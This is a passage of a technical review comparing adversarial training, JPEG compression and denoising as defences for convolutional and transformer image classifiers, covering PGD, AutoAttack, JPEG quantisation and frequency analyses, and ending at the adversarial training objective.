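# Adversarial training, JPEG compression and denoising as defences for convolutional and transformer image classifiers

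## Adversarial attacks, image classifiers and the three defences

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "panda" or "stop sign". Small, deliberately chosen changes to those values can make it return a wrong label even when a person cannot tell the changed picture from the original. Christian Szegedy and colleagues named such pictures adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Three common defences are adversarial training, which retrains the network on adversarial examples, and JPEG compression and denoising, which clean the picture before the network classifies it. How they rank depends on the network, how much the attacker may change the picture and, above all, how much the attacker knows.

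### Measuring a small change

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three per pixel, which most files store as integers from 0 to 255. Researchers generally divide these by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. At 224×224 pixels, a common input size, the list has n = 224·224·3 = 150,528 entries.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines adversarial examples relative to an image x that a classifier f correctly labels y. A second image x′ is an adversarial example for x if f(x′) ≠ y, x′ is a valid image, and the distance between x and x′ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The attacker accepts any wrong label in an untargeted attack but wants a particular one in a targeted attack.

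The distance is usually one of two norms of the difference δ = x′ − x:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}$$

An l∞ budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change every value in the picture, but none by more than four grey levels. An l2 budget caps the total instead, and the attacker can spend it anywhere. Some studies report the mean squared error (MSE), which is the sum of squared changes divided by n. With pixels scaled to [0,1], the conversions are

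$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{n\cdot \mathrm{MSE}}, \qquad \text{average change in grey levels} = 255\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

where "average" means the root mean square. A change of exactly 4/255 at every value gives an MSE of (4/255)² ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ and, at 224×224×3, an l2 norm of about 6.1.

| MSE | Average change in grey levels | l2 norm at 224×224×3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.81 | 1.2 |
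| 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 | 6.1 |
| 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 | 12.2 |

The conversion does not make the budgets equivalent. An attacker with an l2 budget of 6.1 could change every value by four grey levels, but could also change 37 values from black to white, which an l∞ budget of 4/255 forbids. A defence that withstands attacks in one norm may therefore fail in the other. The l2 norm for a given MSE also depends on resolution, so an MSE of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to an l2 norm of 0.35 in a 64×64 picture and 2.2 in a 400×400 one. An ordinary image file cannot store an even change of a quarter of a grey level, the average in the top row, but it can store a change of one level in roughly every fifteenth value.

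Changes this small can matter because there are so many of them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed this for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. For a 224×224 colour image and ε = 4/255, that is about 2,400 times the average weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and if the weights are of similar size, the typical shift is only about six times the average weight. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to appear. They changed the label that GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, gave to a photograph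 by moving the photograph's pixel values about one grey level.

### PGD and AutoAttack

Their method takes a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, takes many. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it for the l∞ norm as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

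Here L is the classifier's loss, which grows as the network with weights θ puts less probability on the true label y. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss. The attacker keeps only the signs of the gradient, moves each value by the step size α, and then applies the projection Π, which returns any value outside the budget to its edge. Suppose the budget is 4/255, the step is 1/255 and a pixel value starts at grey level 100. If its gradient stays positive, the value rises to 101, 102, 103 and 104, then stays at 104 while other pixels keep changing. For the l2 norm, the attacker scales the gradient to unit length instead of taking signs, and shrinks the whole perturbation when its length exceeds the budget.

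PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change within the budget. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, which led the team to conjecture that other attacks relying only on gradients would not do much better.

PGD is a less reliable test of robustness when its loss function guides the attack poorly. Croce and Hein describe a network so confident in its predictions that the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero almost everywhere. An improved version of PGD using that loss reduced the network's accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while other attacks reduced it to about 40%.

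Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not vanish when the network is confident. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves an image into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and searches at random using only the classifier's output scores. A defence fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. Of 49 published defences without random components, 48 had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than in the original paper, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

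The main public leaderboard, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), also uses AutoAttack, with fixed perturbation budgets. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 pictures, these are 8/255 in l∞ and 0.5 in l2. For ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, the l∞ budget is 4/255. The leaderboard excludes classifiers whose gradients are zero, classifiers with random components, and those that run an optimisation loop for each image, because standard attacks can fail on them even if they are not robust. It therefore provides little evidence about JPEG compression or denoising, since JPEG compression rounds numbers, which flattens gradients, and many generative denoisers are random.

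*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that, at 8/255, AutoAttack's changes are so large that simple detectors catch nearly all of them. This is a fair complaint about realism, but a detector is itself a defence that an attacker can adapt to. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods.

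### Four ways to score a classifier

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget. The attack success rate counts only images that the classifier got right to begin with, and gives the share of those that the attack turned wrong. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, spell out how the three fit together:

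$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without clean accuracy. A classifier with 80% clean accuracy that loses a quarter of its correct answers under attack has a robust accuracy of 60%, the same as a classifier with 60% clean accuracy that loses none.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also look for the smallest change that fools the classifier on each image, instead of fixing a budget and counting failures. They run PGD with tiny steps and a budget so large that the projection has no effect, and stop at the first wrong label. MSE90 is the MSE within which 90% of the correctly classified images are fooled by this attack, so a higher value means a more robust classifier. The metric avoids an arbitrary choice of budget but does not measure clean accuracy.

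Both kinds of published score are upper limits on a defence's true robustness, because a better attack can only lower the robust accuracy or find a smaller adversarial change. Computing the exact value is infeasible for networks of useful size.

### How the networks process an image

A convolutional network slides small learned filters over the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge, and its responses at all positions form a feature map, which the next layer filters. The network combines information from distant parts of the image only gradually, over many layers. ResNet-50, which has about 50 layers, is the usual example in robustness studies.

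*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches. With 16×16 patches, a 224×224 picture becomes 196 patches of 768 numbers each. The network turns each patch into a vector with a learned linear map and adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. In each self-attention layer, every vector receives a weighted mixture of information from all the others, with weights that depend on their content, so opposite corners of the picture can interact from the first layer on. A final linear layer predicts the label from the class token. Almost nothing in this design builds in the fact that neighbouring pixels belong together, so the network has to learn it from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found the vision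 transformer a few percentage points less accurate than comparable ResNets when they trained both on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation, and as good or better after training on much larger collections.

Hybrid models add local processing back to the transformer. In the version Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe, a convolutional network runs first, and the transformer takes its patches from the feature maps instead of the pixels. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) also applies the term to two designs that change how the transformer forms its tokens. One merges neighbouring tokens step by step, and the other runs a small transformer inside each patch.

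CLIP differs from all of these more in its training than in its architecture. Its image encoder can be a ResNet or a vision transformer. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the image encoder together with a text encoder on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. For each batch of N pictures and N captions, training moves the vectors of the N matching pairs closer together and those of the N² − N mismatched pairs further apart.

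CLIP can be made into a classifier in two ways, and results for one may not carry over to the other. Zero-shot use requires no further training. The user writes a caption such as "a photo of a dog" for each class, and the model predicts the class whose caption vector is most similar to the image vector. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) points out that this is the same as putting a linear classifier on the image encoder, with weights that come from text. The other way is to discard the text encoder, freeze the image encoder, and train a small classifier on its output with labelled pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use CLIP this way. Freezing the encoder gives no protection in itself, because an attacker can still compute gradients through it back to the pixels.

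Radford and colleagues call zero-shot CLIP "much more robust" than ImageNet classifiers of equal accuracy. They mean robustness to natural shifts, such as sketches in place of photographs, and this is separate from robustness to adversarial attacks.

### Where each defence acts

Adversarial training changes the network's weights. During training, the developer attacks the current network, usually with PGD, and trains it to classify the resulting images correctly. At test time, the network runs like any other, and the defence does not alter the input image.

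The JPEG defence compresses and decompresses each image before passing it to the classifier. Compression discards fine detail, ideally including the attacker's changes.

Denoising, like JPEG compression, is applied to the image before it reaches the classifier. A filter or a separate neural network estimates the unperturbed image. In a variant called purification, a generative model rebuilds the whole image.

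Adversarial training replaces the classifier f with an improved version, while the two preprocessing defences replace f(x) with f(T(x)), where T is the cleaning step. Developers can also combine the two approaches, or retrain f on cleaned pictures so that it adapts to the output of T. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues retrain f in this way.

### What the attacker knows

NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. White-box attackers have full knowledge, black-box attackers have little or none but can often send queries, and grey-box attackers fall anywhere in between. For preprocessing defences, it is more useful to classify attacks by whether they take the preprocessing transform T into account.

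In a defence-unaware attack, the attacker uses the classifier's weights to compute a perturbation that fools it, without allowing for any cleaning step in front. The same PGD run therefore takes full account of adversarial training, because that defence is in the weights, but ignores a JPEG step placed before an ordinary classifier. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence, and call resisting them "an absolute bare-minimum". They base this on Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a designer should assume the method will become known and keep secret only what is easy to replace, such as a key.

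A transfer attack needs no access to the target's weights. The attacker computes adversarial examples on a substitute network and submits them to the target. The attack relies on the finding in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that different networks often misclassify the same adversarial examples.

Query-based attacks use only the system's outputs, either its confidence scores or just the final label. The attacker sends many slightly different pictures and keeps the changes that help. According to NIST, recent methods can succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Because the outputs come from f(T(x)), the attacker is searching for pictures that fool the classifier after preprocessing, even without knowing that the preprocessing exists.

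An adaptive attack uses full knowledge of the defence and targets the whole pipeline. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack constructed after the defender has completely specified the defence. For preprocessing, the attacker maximises the loss of f(T(x′)) instead of f(x′), with a workaround if T has no usable gradient. However, an evaluation described as adaptive may still be inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defences they re-examined, although the developers of nearly all of them had run their own adaptive evaluations.

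## How JPEG compression and denoising remove perturbations

JPEG compression and denoising can only work if the perturbation differs from the picture in a way that they can exploit. Defenders usually assume that a perturbation varies quickly from pixel to pixel, while most of a photograph's content varies slowly, but an attacker can choose a perturbation for which this is false. Both methods also remove part of the picture, and convolutional networks and transformers may depend on that part to different degrees.

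### JPEG step by step

A JPEG encoder starts by converting red, green and blue into one brightness channel, Y, and two colour-difference channels. Hamilton (1992), in *JPEG File Interchange Format*, gives the conversion:

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$
$$C_b = -0.1687R - 0.3313G + 0.5B + 128$$
$$C_r = 0.5R - 0.4187G - 0.0813B + 128$$

The encoder then usually reduces the resolution of the two colour channels, a step called chroma subsampling. The Independent JPEG Group's widely used library halves it in both directions by default (Lane 1998, *jcparam.c*), so each 2×2 block of pixels shares one pair of colour values. Encoders often compute these values by averaging the four pixels. If a perturbation alternates in colour from one pixel to the next and doesn't change brightness, the averaging removes it completely.

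Next, the encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 values, subtracts 128 from every value, and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block. ITU's *Digital Compression and Coding of Continuous-Tone Still Images* (1992), the JPEG standard, defines it as

$$S_{vu} = \tfrac{1}{4} C_u C_v \sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} s_{yx} \cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

where C is 1/√2 for index 0 and 1 otherwise. The 64 coefficients measure how much of each of 64 cosine patterns the block contains. S₀₀ is proportional to the block's average value, S₀₁ measures a slow change from left to right, and S₇₇ measures something close to a checkerboard. An inverse formula recovers the block exactly, so the DCT itself discards nothing.

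The loss comes from quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size Q from a table and rounds to the nearest integer, and the decoder multiplies by the same step:

$$\hat S_{vu} = Q_{vu}\cdot \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{S_{vu}}{Q_{vu}}\right)$$

The encoder also packs the integers into fewer bits, but this is lossless, so it doesn't affect the classifier. The decoder inverts the DCT, adds 128, clips the values to the range 0 to 255, enlarges the colour channels and converts back to red, green and blue.

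Most encoders take their step sizes from two example tables in an annex to the standard, ISO/IEC's *Examples and guidelines* (1993). The brightness steps run from 10 at a low frequency to 121 at a high one, and most colour steps are 99. These values come from experiments on what people can see and were not chosen with classifiers in mind. Halving every step usually makes the decoded picture "nearly indistinguishable" from the original to a human viewer.

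The quality setting q, from 1 to 100, scales both tables. In Lane's code the scale is a percentage s:

$$s = \begin{cases} 5000/q & q < 50 \\ 200 - 2q & q \ge 50\end{cases} \qquad Q = \left\lfloor \frac{s\cdot Q_{\text{base}} + 50}{100} \right\rfloor$$

with Q limited to between 1 and 255. Quality 50 uses the tables as printed. Quality 75, the library's default, halves them. At quality 100 every step is 1, and very little rounding remains.

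### A worked example at quality 75

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) also chose quality 75 for their JPEG defence in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*. At this setting, the brightness step is 50 for the highest frequency, S₇₇, and 6 for the lowest horizontal one, S₀₁.

The squared changes to a block's 64 pixel values have the same sum as the squared changes to its 64 DCT coefficients. For a brightness perturbation with a root mean square amplitude of *a* grey levels in each block, that sum is 64a². If the perturbation falls entirely in one coefficient, that coefficient therefore changes by √(64a²) = 8a.

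Suppose that a = 2, which changes the coefficient by 16, and that the clean coefficient is a multiple of the quantisation step, such as zero. At the highest frequency, where the step is 50, 16/50 = 0.32 rounds to 0 and the perturbation is removed. At the lowest horizontal frequency, where the step is 6, 16/6 = 2.67 rounds to 3, so the decoder returns a change of 3 × 6 = 18. The perturbation remains and has grown from 2 to 2.25 grey levels.

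Rounding can also enlarge a high-frequency perturbation. With a = 4, the DCT coefficient changes by 32. Dividing by the quantisation step of 50 gives 0.64, which rounds to 1, so the decoder returns 50. The classifier then receives a perturbation of 6.25 grey levels instead of the attacker's 4.

Rounding removes a change to a coefficient at a rounding point if the change is smaller than half a step (a < Q/16). The thresholds below apply to perturbations that fall entirely in one brightness coefficient.

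| Quality | Step, lowest horizontal frequency | Removes *a* below | Step, highest frequency | Removes *a* below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 1.75 | 248 | 15.5 |
| 50 | 11 | 0.69 | 99 | 6.2 |
| 75 | 6 | 0.38 | 50 | 3.1 |
| 90 | 2 | 0.13 | 20 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 |

Most clean coefficients fall between rounding points. If the clean value is equally likely to be anywhere between two multiples of 50, a change of 16 vanishes 68% of the time and becomes a change of 50 the other 32%, so rounding alone leaves the average change at 16. Rounding helps only where clean coefficients cluster near zero, because a change of +16 vanishes for any clean value between −25 and 9. In photographs, that clustering occurs mainly at high frequencies.

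Real perturbations also rarely change only one coefficient. If an attacker's change of two grey levels per pixel is spread evenly over all 64 coefficients, each changes by only about 2. The smallest brightness step at quality 75 is 5, so this is less than half a step. Many high-frequency coefficients are near zero and round back to zero, which removes their share of the perturbation. Low-frequency coefficients have larger and more scattered clean values, so some of their changes survive rounding. An even spread favours JPEG, and an attacker who knows about the compression can do better by concentrating the perturbation where the steps are small.

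### Denoisers from the median filter to diffusion

A median filter replaces each pixel value with the median of a small window around it. In a 3×3 window, an attacker who alters up to four of the nine values, by any amount, cannot push the result outside the range of the other five. The defence therefore relies on the perturbation consisting of isolated outliers. PGD with an l∞ budget can change every value in the picture, so it does not produce isolated outliers. If it raises a whole region by four grey levels, the median there also rises by four.

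Non-local means, which Buades, Coll and Morel introduced in 2005, averages pixels that have similar surroundings, even if they are far apart:

$$\hat x_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,x'_j}{\sum_j w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|P_i - P_j\|^2}{h^2}\right)$$

Here Pᵢ is the patch around pixel i, and h controls how similar two patches must be to count. A brick wall contains hundreds of nearly identical patches, and averaging them cancels noise that differs from patch to patch. An adversarial perturbation may not cancel, because the attacker computes it from the picture's content and may change similar patches in similar ways. Guo and colleagues also tested a more drastic patch-based method, image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from a database of a million 5×5 patches taken from clean training images. The classifier then receives only pixels from clean images, but the attacked pixels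 still determine which patches the algorithm picks.

Total variation minimisation looks for the smoothest picture that still resembles the input. The version that Guo and colleagues use first keeps a random half of the pixels, marked by a mask X, and then solves

$$\min_z \; \|X \odot (z - x')\|_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

$$\mathrm{TV}(z) = \sum_k \left[\sum_i \|z(i,:,k) - z(i-1,:,k)\|_2 + \sum_j \|z(:,j,k) - z(:,j-1,k)\|_2\right]$$

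with λ = 0.03. (Their printed formula has 1 − X where their text implies X, which makes no practical difference when the mask keeps half the pixels.) The first term holds z close to the kept pixels, and the second adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and columns in each colour channel k. If a perturbation alternates between +2 and −2 grey levels, neighbours differ by 4 everywhere and the penalty is high. If the same two grey levels form one slow wave across 224 pixels, neighbours differ by less than 0.06 and the penalty hardly registers. Guo and colleagues justify the method by saying that adversarial perturbations "tend to be small and localized". Small is right, but localised does not describe PGD.

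Learned denoisers replace such hand-written assumptions with training data. DnCNN, a convolutional network that Kai Zhang and colleagues published in 2017, estimates the noise and subtracts it. The developer adds random noise n to each clean picture x and trains the network r to minimise ‖r(x + n) − n‖². The cleaned version of an input x′ is then x′ − r(x′). The network learns to remove the kind of noise it saw in training, normally Gaussian, and an adversarial perturbation is not a typical sample of Gaussian noise.

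Fangzhou Liao and colleagues (2018) observed that a denoiser can bring a picture very close to the original in pixel values and still leave a small error that grows from layer to layer inside the classifier. They therefore trained their high-level representation guided denoiser to minimise the difference in the classifier's features instead of pixel values. The loss is ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁, where x is the original picture, x̂ is the cleaned picture and f_l is the output of a late layer l. They trained the denoiser on pairs of clean and adversarial pictures, so it depends on future attacks resembling those in the training set.

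Newer designs share this reliance. *Trans-defense* (Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) splits the picture into frequency bands with a wavelet transform and uses a transformer to combine the bands with ordinary image features. Its CIFAR-10 experiments used a perturbation budget of 0.15 for training and 0.05 for testing, about 38 and 13 grey levels, both above the usual 8. Learned compression, which replaces JPEG's fixed cosine patterns with a trained network, lies between JPEG and these denoisers.

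Diffusion purification uses a generative model, one trained to produce new pictures, and does not need to see any attacks in training. DiffPure (2022) is the best-known version. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, set out the underlying equations. A diffusion model comes with a schedule of noise levels β₁, β₂, …, and with αₜ = 1 − βₜ and ᾱₜ the product of the α's up to step t, adding noise up to a chosen step t* amounts to

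$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, I)$$

The defender then runs the model backwards from t* to 0, one step at a time:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

The network ε_θ predicts the noise in the current picture, and z is fresh random noise of size σₜ. The classifier receives x₀.

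Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they usually do in diffusion models, and ᾱ at t* is 0.9. The added noise then has a standard deviation of about 40 grey levels, while a perturbation of 8 grey levels shrinks to 7.6. Someone who knew the pattern could still find it. In a 32×32 colour picture, a perturbation of 8 grey levels at every value stands out by about ten standard deviations along its own direction, because small changes add up across the values, as they do in a linear classifier. Purification works to the extent that the model treats the pattern as noise rather than as part of the picture, so it relies on the perturbation not looking like natural image content.

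If t* is too small, the perturbation survives, and if it is too large, the model adds false details and may produce a different object. A related method uses an energy-based model, which assigns low energy to plausible images, and moves the input toward lower energy in many small, noisy steps. The measured robustness of these methods depends heavily on how well the attacker can compute gradients through all the steps. Another way of combining noise with denoising gives mathematical guarantees of robustness.

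### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency noise?

Most of these methods remove high-frequency variation more readily than low-frequency variation, so their effectiveness depends largely on whether perturbations are high-frequency. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018), in *SHIELD*, a defence built on JPEG, say that attacks are not designed to match the frequency content of natural pictures, so they tend to add high-frequency components that quantisation can remove. Pramanick and colleagues likewise found most of the damage in the high-frequency wavelet bands of attacked pictures.

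Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured the frequency content of adversarial perturbations. They ran PGD on every picture in a test set, subtracted each clean picture from its successful adversarial version, and averaged the spectra of the differences. For an ordinarily trained network, the average spectrum was roughly flat. Natural pictures have most of their energy at low frequencies, so these perturbations had a larger share of high-frequency energy than natural pictures do, but a substantial part of their energy was still at low frequencies. For an adversarially trained network, the perturbations, like natural pictures, had most of their energy at low frequencies.

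The frequency of an adversarial perturbation therefore depends on the network and, as Yin and colleagues point out, on how the attacker constructs the perturbation. An attacker whose perturbations happen to use high frequencies may be able to use other frequencies instead.

Yin and colleagues added one pure wave pattern at a time to the test pictures and recorded the error rate for each frequency. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ordinarily trained networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Yin and colleagues concluded that an attacker who searches the low-frequency range will easily find errors, and that no method based on removing high frequencies should be expected to withstand worst-case attacks. The inference is reasonable, but the experiment does not prove it, because the waves were fixed patterns rather than optimised attacks, and their l2 norm on CIFAR-10 was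 4, eight times RobustBench's budget.

Counting the directions left to the attacker supports the same conclusion. If JPEG kept only the 4×4 lowest-frequency coefficients of each 8×8 block, the attacker would lose three quarters of the directions but still have about 37,600 in a 224×224 colour image without chroma subsampling. Small changes to that many coefficients can still add up.

Classifiers can also use high frequencies to recognise images. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on images with the low frequencies removed, and the classifiers reached over 50% accuracy using detail that people can barely see. Pramanick and colleagues chose not to delete the high-frequency wavelet bands because doing so would reduce clean accuracy.

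Frequency also cannot explain some results at all. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog, expecting it to classify foggy pictures more accurately, but accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Two disturbances with the same spectrum can thus affect a classifier very differently, because this kind of spectrum shows how strong each wave is but not how the waves line up.

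### What convolution and attention do to different frequencies

Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, argue that self-attention is a low-pass filter, which suppresses fast variation, and convolution is a high-pass filter, which amplifies it. Attention smooths its input because its weights are all positive, so each output is an average. To check their claim, they took the Fourier transform of the feature maps after each layer. In a vision transformer, the attention layers nearly always reduced the high-frequency part and the layers between them increased it. In a ResNet, high frequencies grew stronger.

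They also added random noise in narrow frequency bands to the input pictures. The ResNet lost more accuracy to high-frequency noise, and the vision transformer lost more to low-frequency noise. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) blurred away the high frequencies of ImageNet pictures and likewise found that convolutional networks relied more on those frequencies than transformers did.

*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) later made the stronger claim that an attention block can act only as a low-pass filter. Multiple heads, skip connections and feed-forward layers slow the loss of high frequencies with depth, but they cannot reverse it because they amplify low and high frequencies alike. This is not fully consistent with Park and Kim's measurements, in which attention in the earliest layers increased the high frequencies. The theory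 concerns the effect of many layers together, so a few early exceptions may not contradict it, but not every attention layer can be described simply as a low-pass filter.

Applying these results to JPEG is also complicated because the frequencies in a transformer's feature maps differ from those JPEG uses. A transformer with 16×16 patches has one vector per patch, so the fastest variation its feature maps can represent repeats every 32 pixels. JPEG's slowest cosine pattern, apart from the block average, repeats every 16 pixels. The attention layers therefore smooth only variation that is slower than the patterns JPEG treats as high-frequency. Fine detail within a patch enters through the learned linear map at the start of the transformer, and attention does not prevent that map from responding to it. For JPEG, the experiment with noisy input pictures is better evidence than the analysis of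 feature maps, because it concerns frequencies measured in pixels.

In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured a network's sensitivity by taking the Fourier transform of its input gradient, the same gradient that PGD follows. They found that the frequencies to which a network is most sensitive depend on the dataset and the training method as well as the architecture. For example, adversarial training moved the perturbations of Yin and colleagues to low frequencies.

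### Predictions for networks behind a JPEG step

When an attack is not designed around the defence, PGD may concentrate the perturbation at frequencies to which the network is sensitive. If so, perturbations against a convolutional network should contain more high-frequency energy than those against a transformer. JPEG should then remove more of them and recover more accuracy for the convolutional network. Measured spectra for ResNet and vision transformers can be used to check the difference in high-frequency energy directly. Hybrid models, which apply convolution before attention, should probably fall in between.

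On clean pictures, however, a transformer that relies less on fine texture should have the advantage. It should lose less accuracy when JPEG removes that texture, so it can tolerate a lower quality setting. This partly offsets the first prediction, because a lower setting also removes more of the perturbation at low frequencies. At quality 20, the step for the lowest horizontal frequency is 28 instead of 6.

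Both predictions change if the attacker accounts for the JPEG step. The attacker can then move the perturbation to frequencies that survive compression, and a convolutional network should lose most of its apparent advantage. A transformer might even be worse off if its weakness to random low-frequency noise extends to deliberate perturbations. Park and Kim did not test that.

JPEG compression should add little protection to an adversarially trained network, whether convolutional or transformer. The perturbations that fool such a network are concentrated at low frequencies, at least in the convolutional network that Yin and colleagues tested, and JPEG preserves low frequencies best.

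### What cleaning costs

Even with no attacker, a classifier trained on ordinary photographs makes more mistakes on cleaned images, because cleaning makes them slightly different from the photographs it was trained on. JPEG leaves visible edges between blocks and ripples around sharp outlines. Median filtering and total variation minimisation flatten texture. Diffusion models replace real detail with plausible invented detail.

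Yin and colleagues measured the effect for JPEG on CIFAR-10, averaging over five levels of compression. All five networks are convolutional and have the same architecture.

| Network | Accuracy on clean pictures | After JPEG compression | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.3% | 80.1% | 16.2 |
| Trained with Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 90.8% | 2.9 |
| Adversarially trained | 87.3% | 85.4% | 1.8 |
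| Low frequencies only | 92.4% | 84.1% | 8.3 |
| High frequencies only | 93.8% | 64.0% | 29.8 |

The last two networks had a filter in front of them during training and testing. The one restricted to high frequencies lost the most accuracy, which fits the prediction that compression reduces accuracy more for classifiers that rely on fine detail. The losses are probably larger than they would be on ImageNet, because a 32×32 picture contains only 16 blocks and much of its content is at the frequencies that JPEG cuts.

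Gentler compression damages the picture less but also removes less of the perturbation. Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018), in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, using an iterative method similar to PGD with a budget of 15 grey levels. The classifier's accuracy on 1,000 pictures fell to 1.6%. JPEG compression with an average error of about 7 grey levels raised accuracy to only 3.1%, while an error of about 14 grey levels raised it to 45.2%. At 18 grey levels, accuracy fell to 39.3% because the extra damage to the picture outweighed the benefit. In this test, compression helped most when it changed the picture about as much as the attacker was allowed to.

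Aydemir and colleagues expected JPEG2000, a later format that does not use blocks, to do better than JPEG. They reasoned that JPEG's block edges, which appear at the same positions in every picture, could make different pictures look more alike. At equal compression error the two formats were close, with best results of 46.1% for JPEG2000 and 45.2% for JPEG against the iterative attack. JPEG2000 was clearly better only when both formats compressed as far as the software allowed, but its files were also much smaller at that setting, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of block edges.

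The same limit applies to denoisers. Das and colleagues tried median filters with windows of 3 and 5 pixels, and ruled out windows of 7 pixels or more because accuracy became extremely poor.

The usual remedy is to retrain the classifier on cleaned pictures. Das and colleagues, who call this vaccination, retrained classifiers on JPEG-compressed pictures, especially at low quality settings, and report that accuracy against strong perturbations rose by more than 7 percentage points. Guo and colleagues also retrain, as do Pramanick and colleagues, who use adversarial pictures that have passed through the denoiser.

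Retraining complicates the evidence, however, because it changes the classifier's weights. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues computed adversarial examples on the original ResNet-50 and tested them on networks retrained on transformed images. Some of those examples would have failed against any network with different weights, even without a cleaning step. To separate the effect of retraining from that of cleaning, researchers need to also test the retrained network without the cleaning step, or compute the attack on the retrained network.

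## Adversarial training and its results on convolutional networks and transformers

Researchers have benchmarked adversarial training far more than JPEG compression or denoising. Their results provide enough data to estimate how much it reduces clean accuracy and whether it works better on convolutional networks or transformers.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss over pictures x with labels y. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each picture with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

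$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

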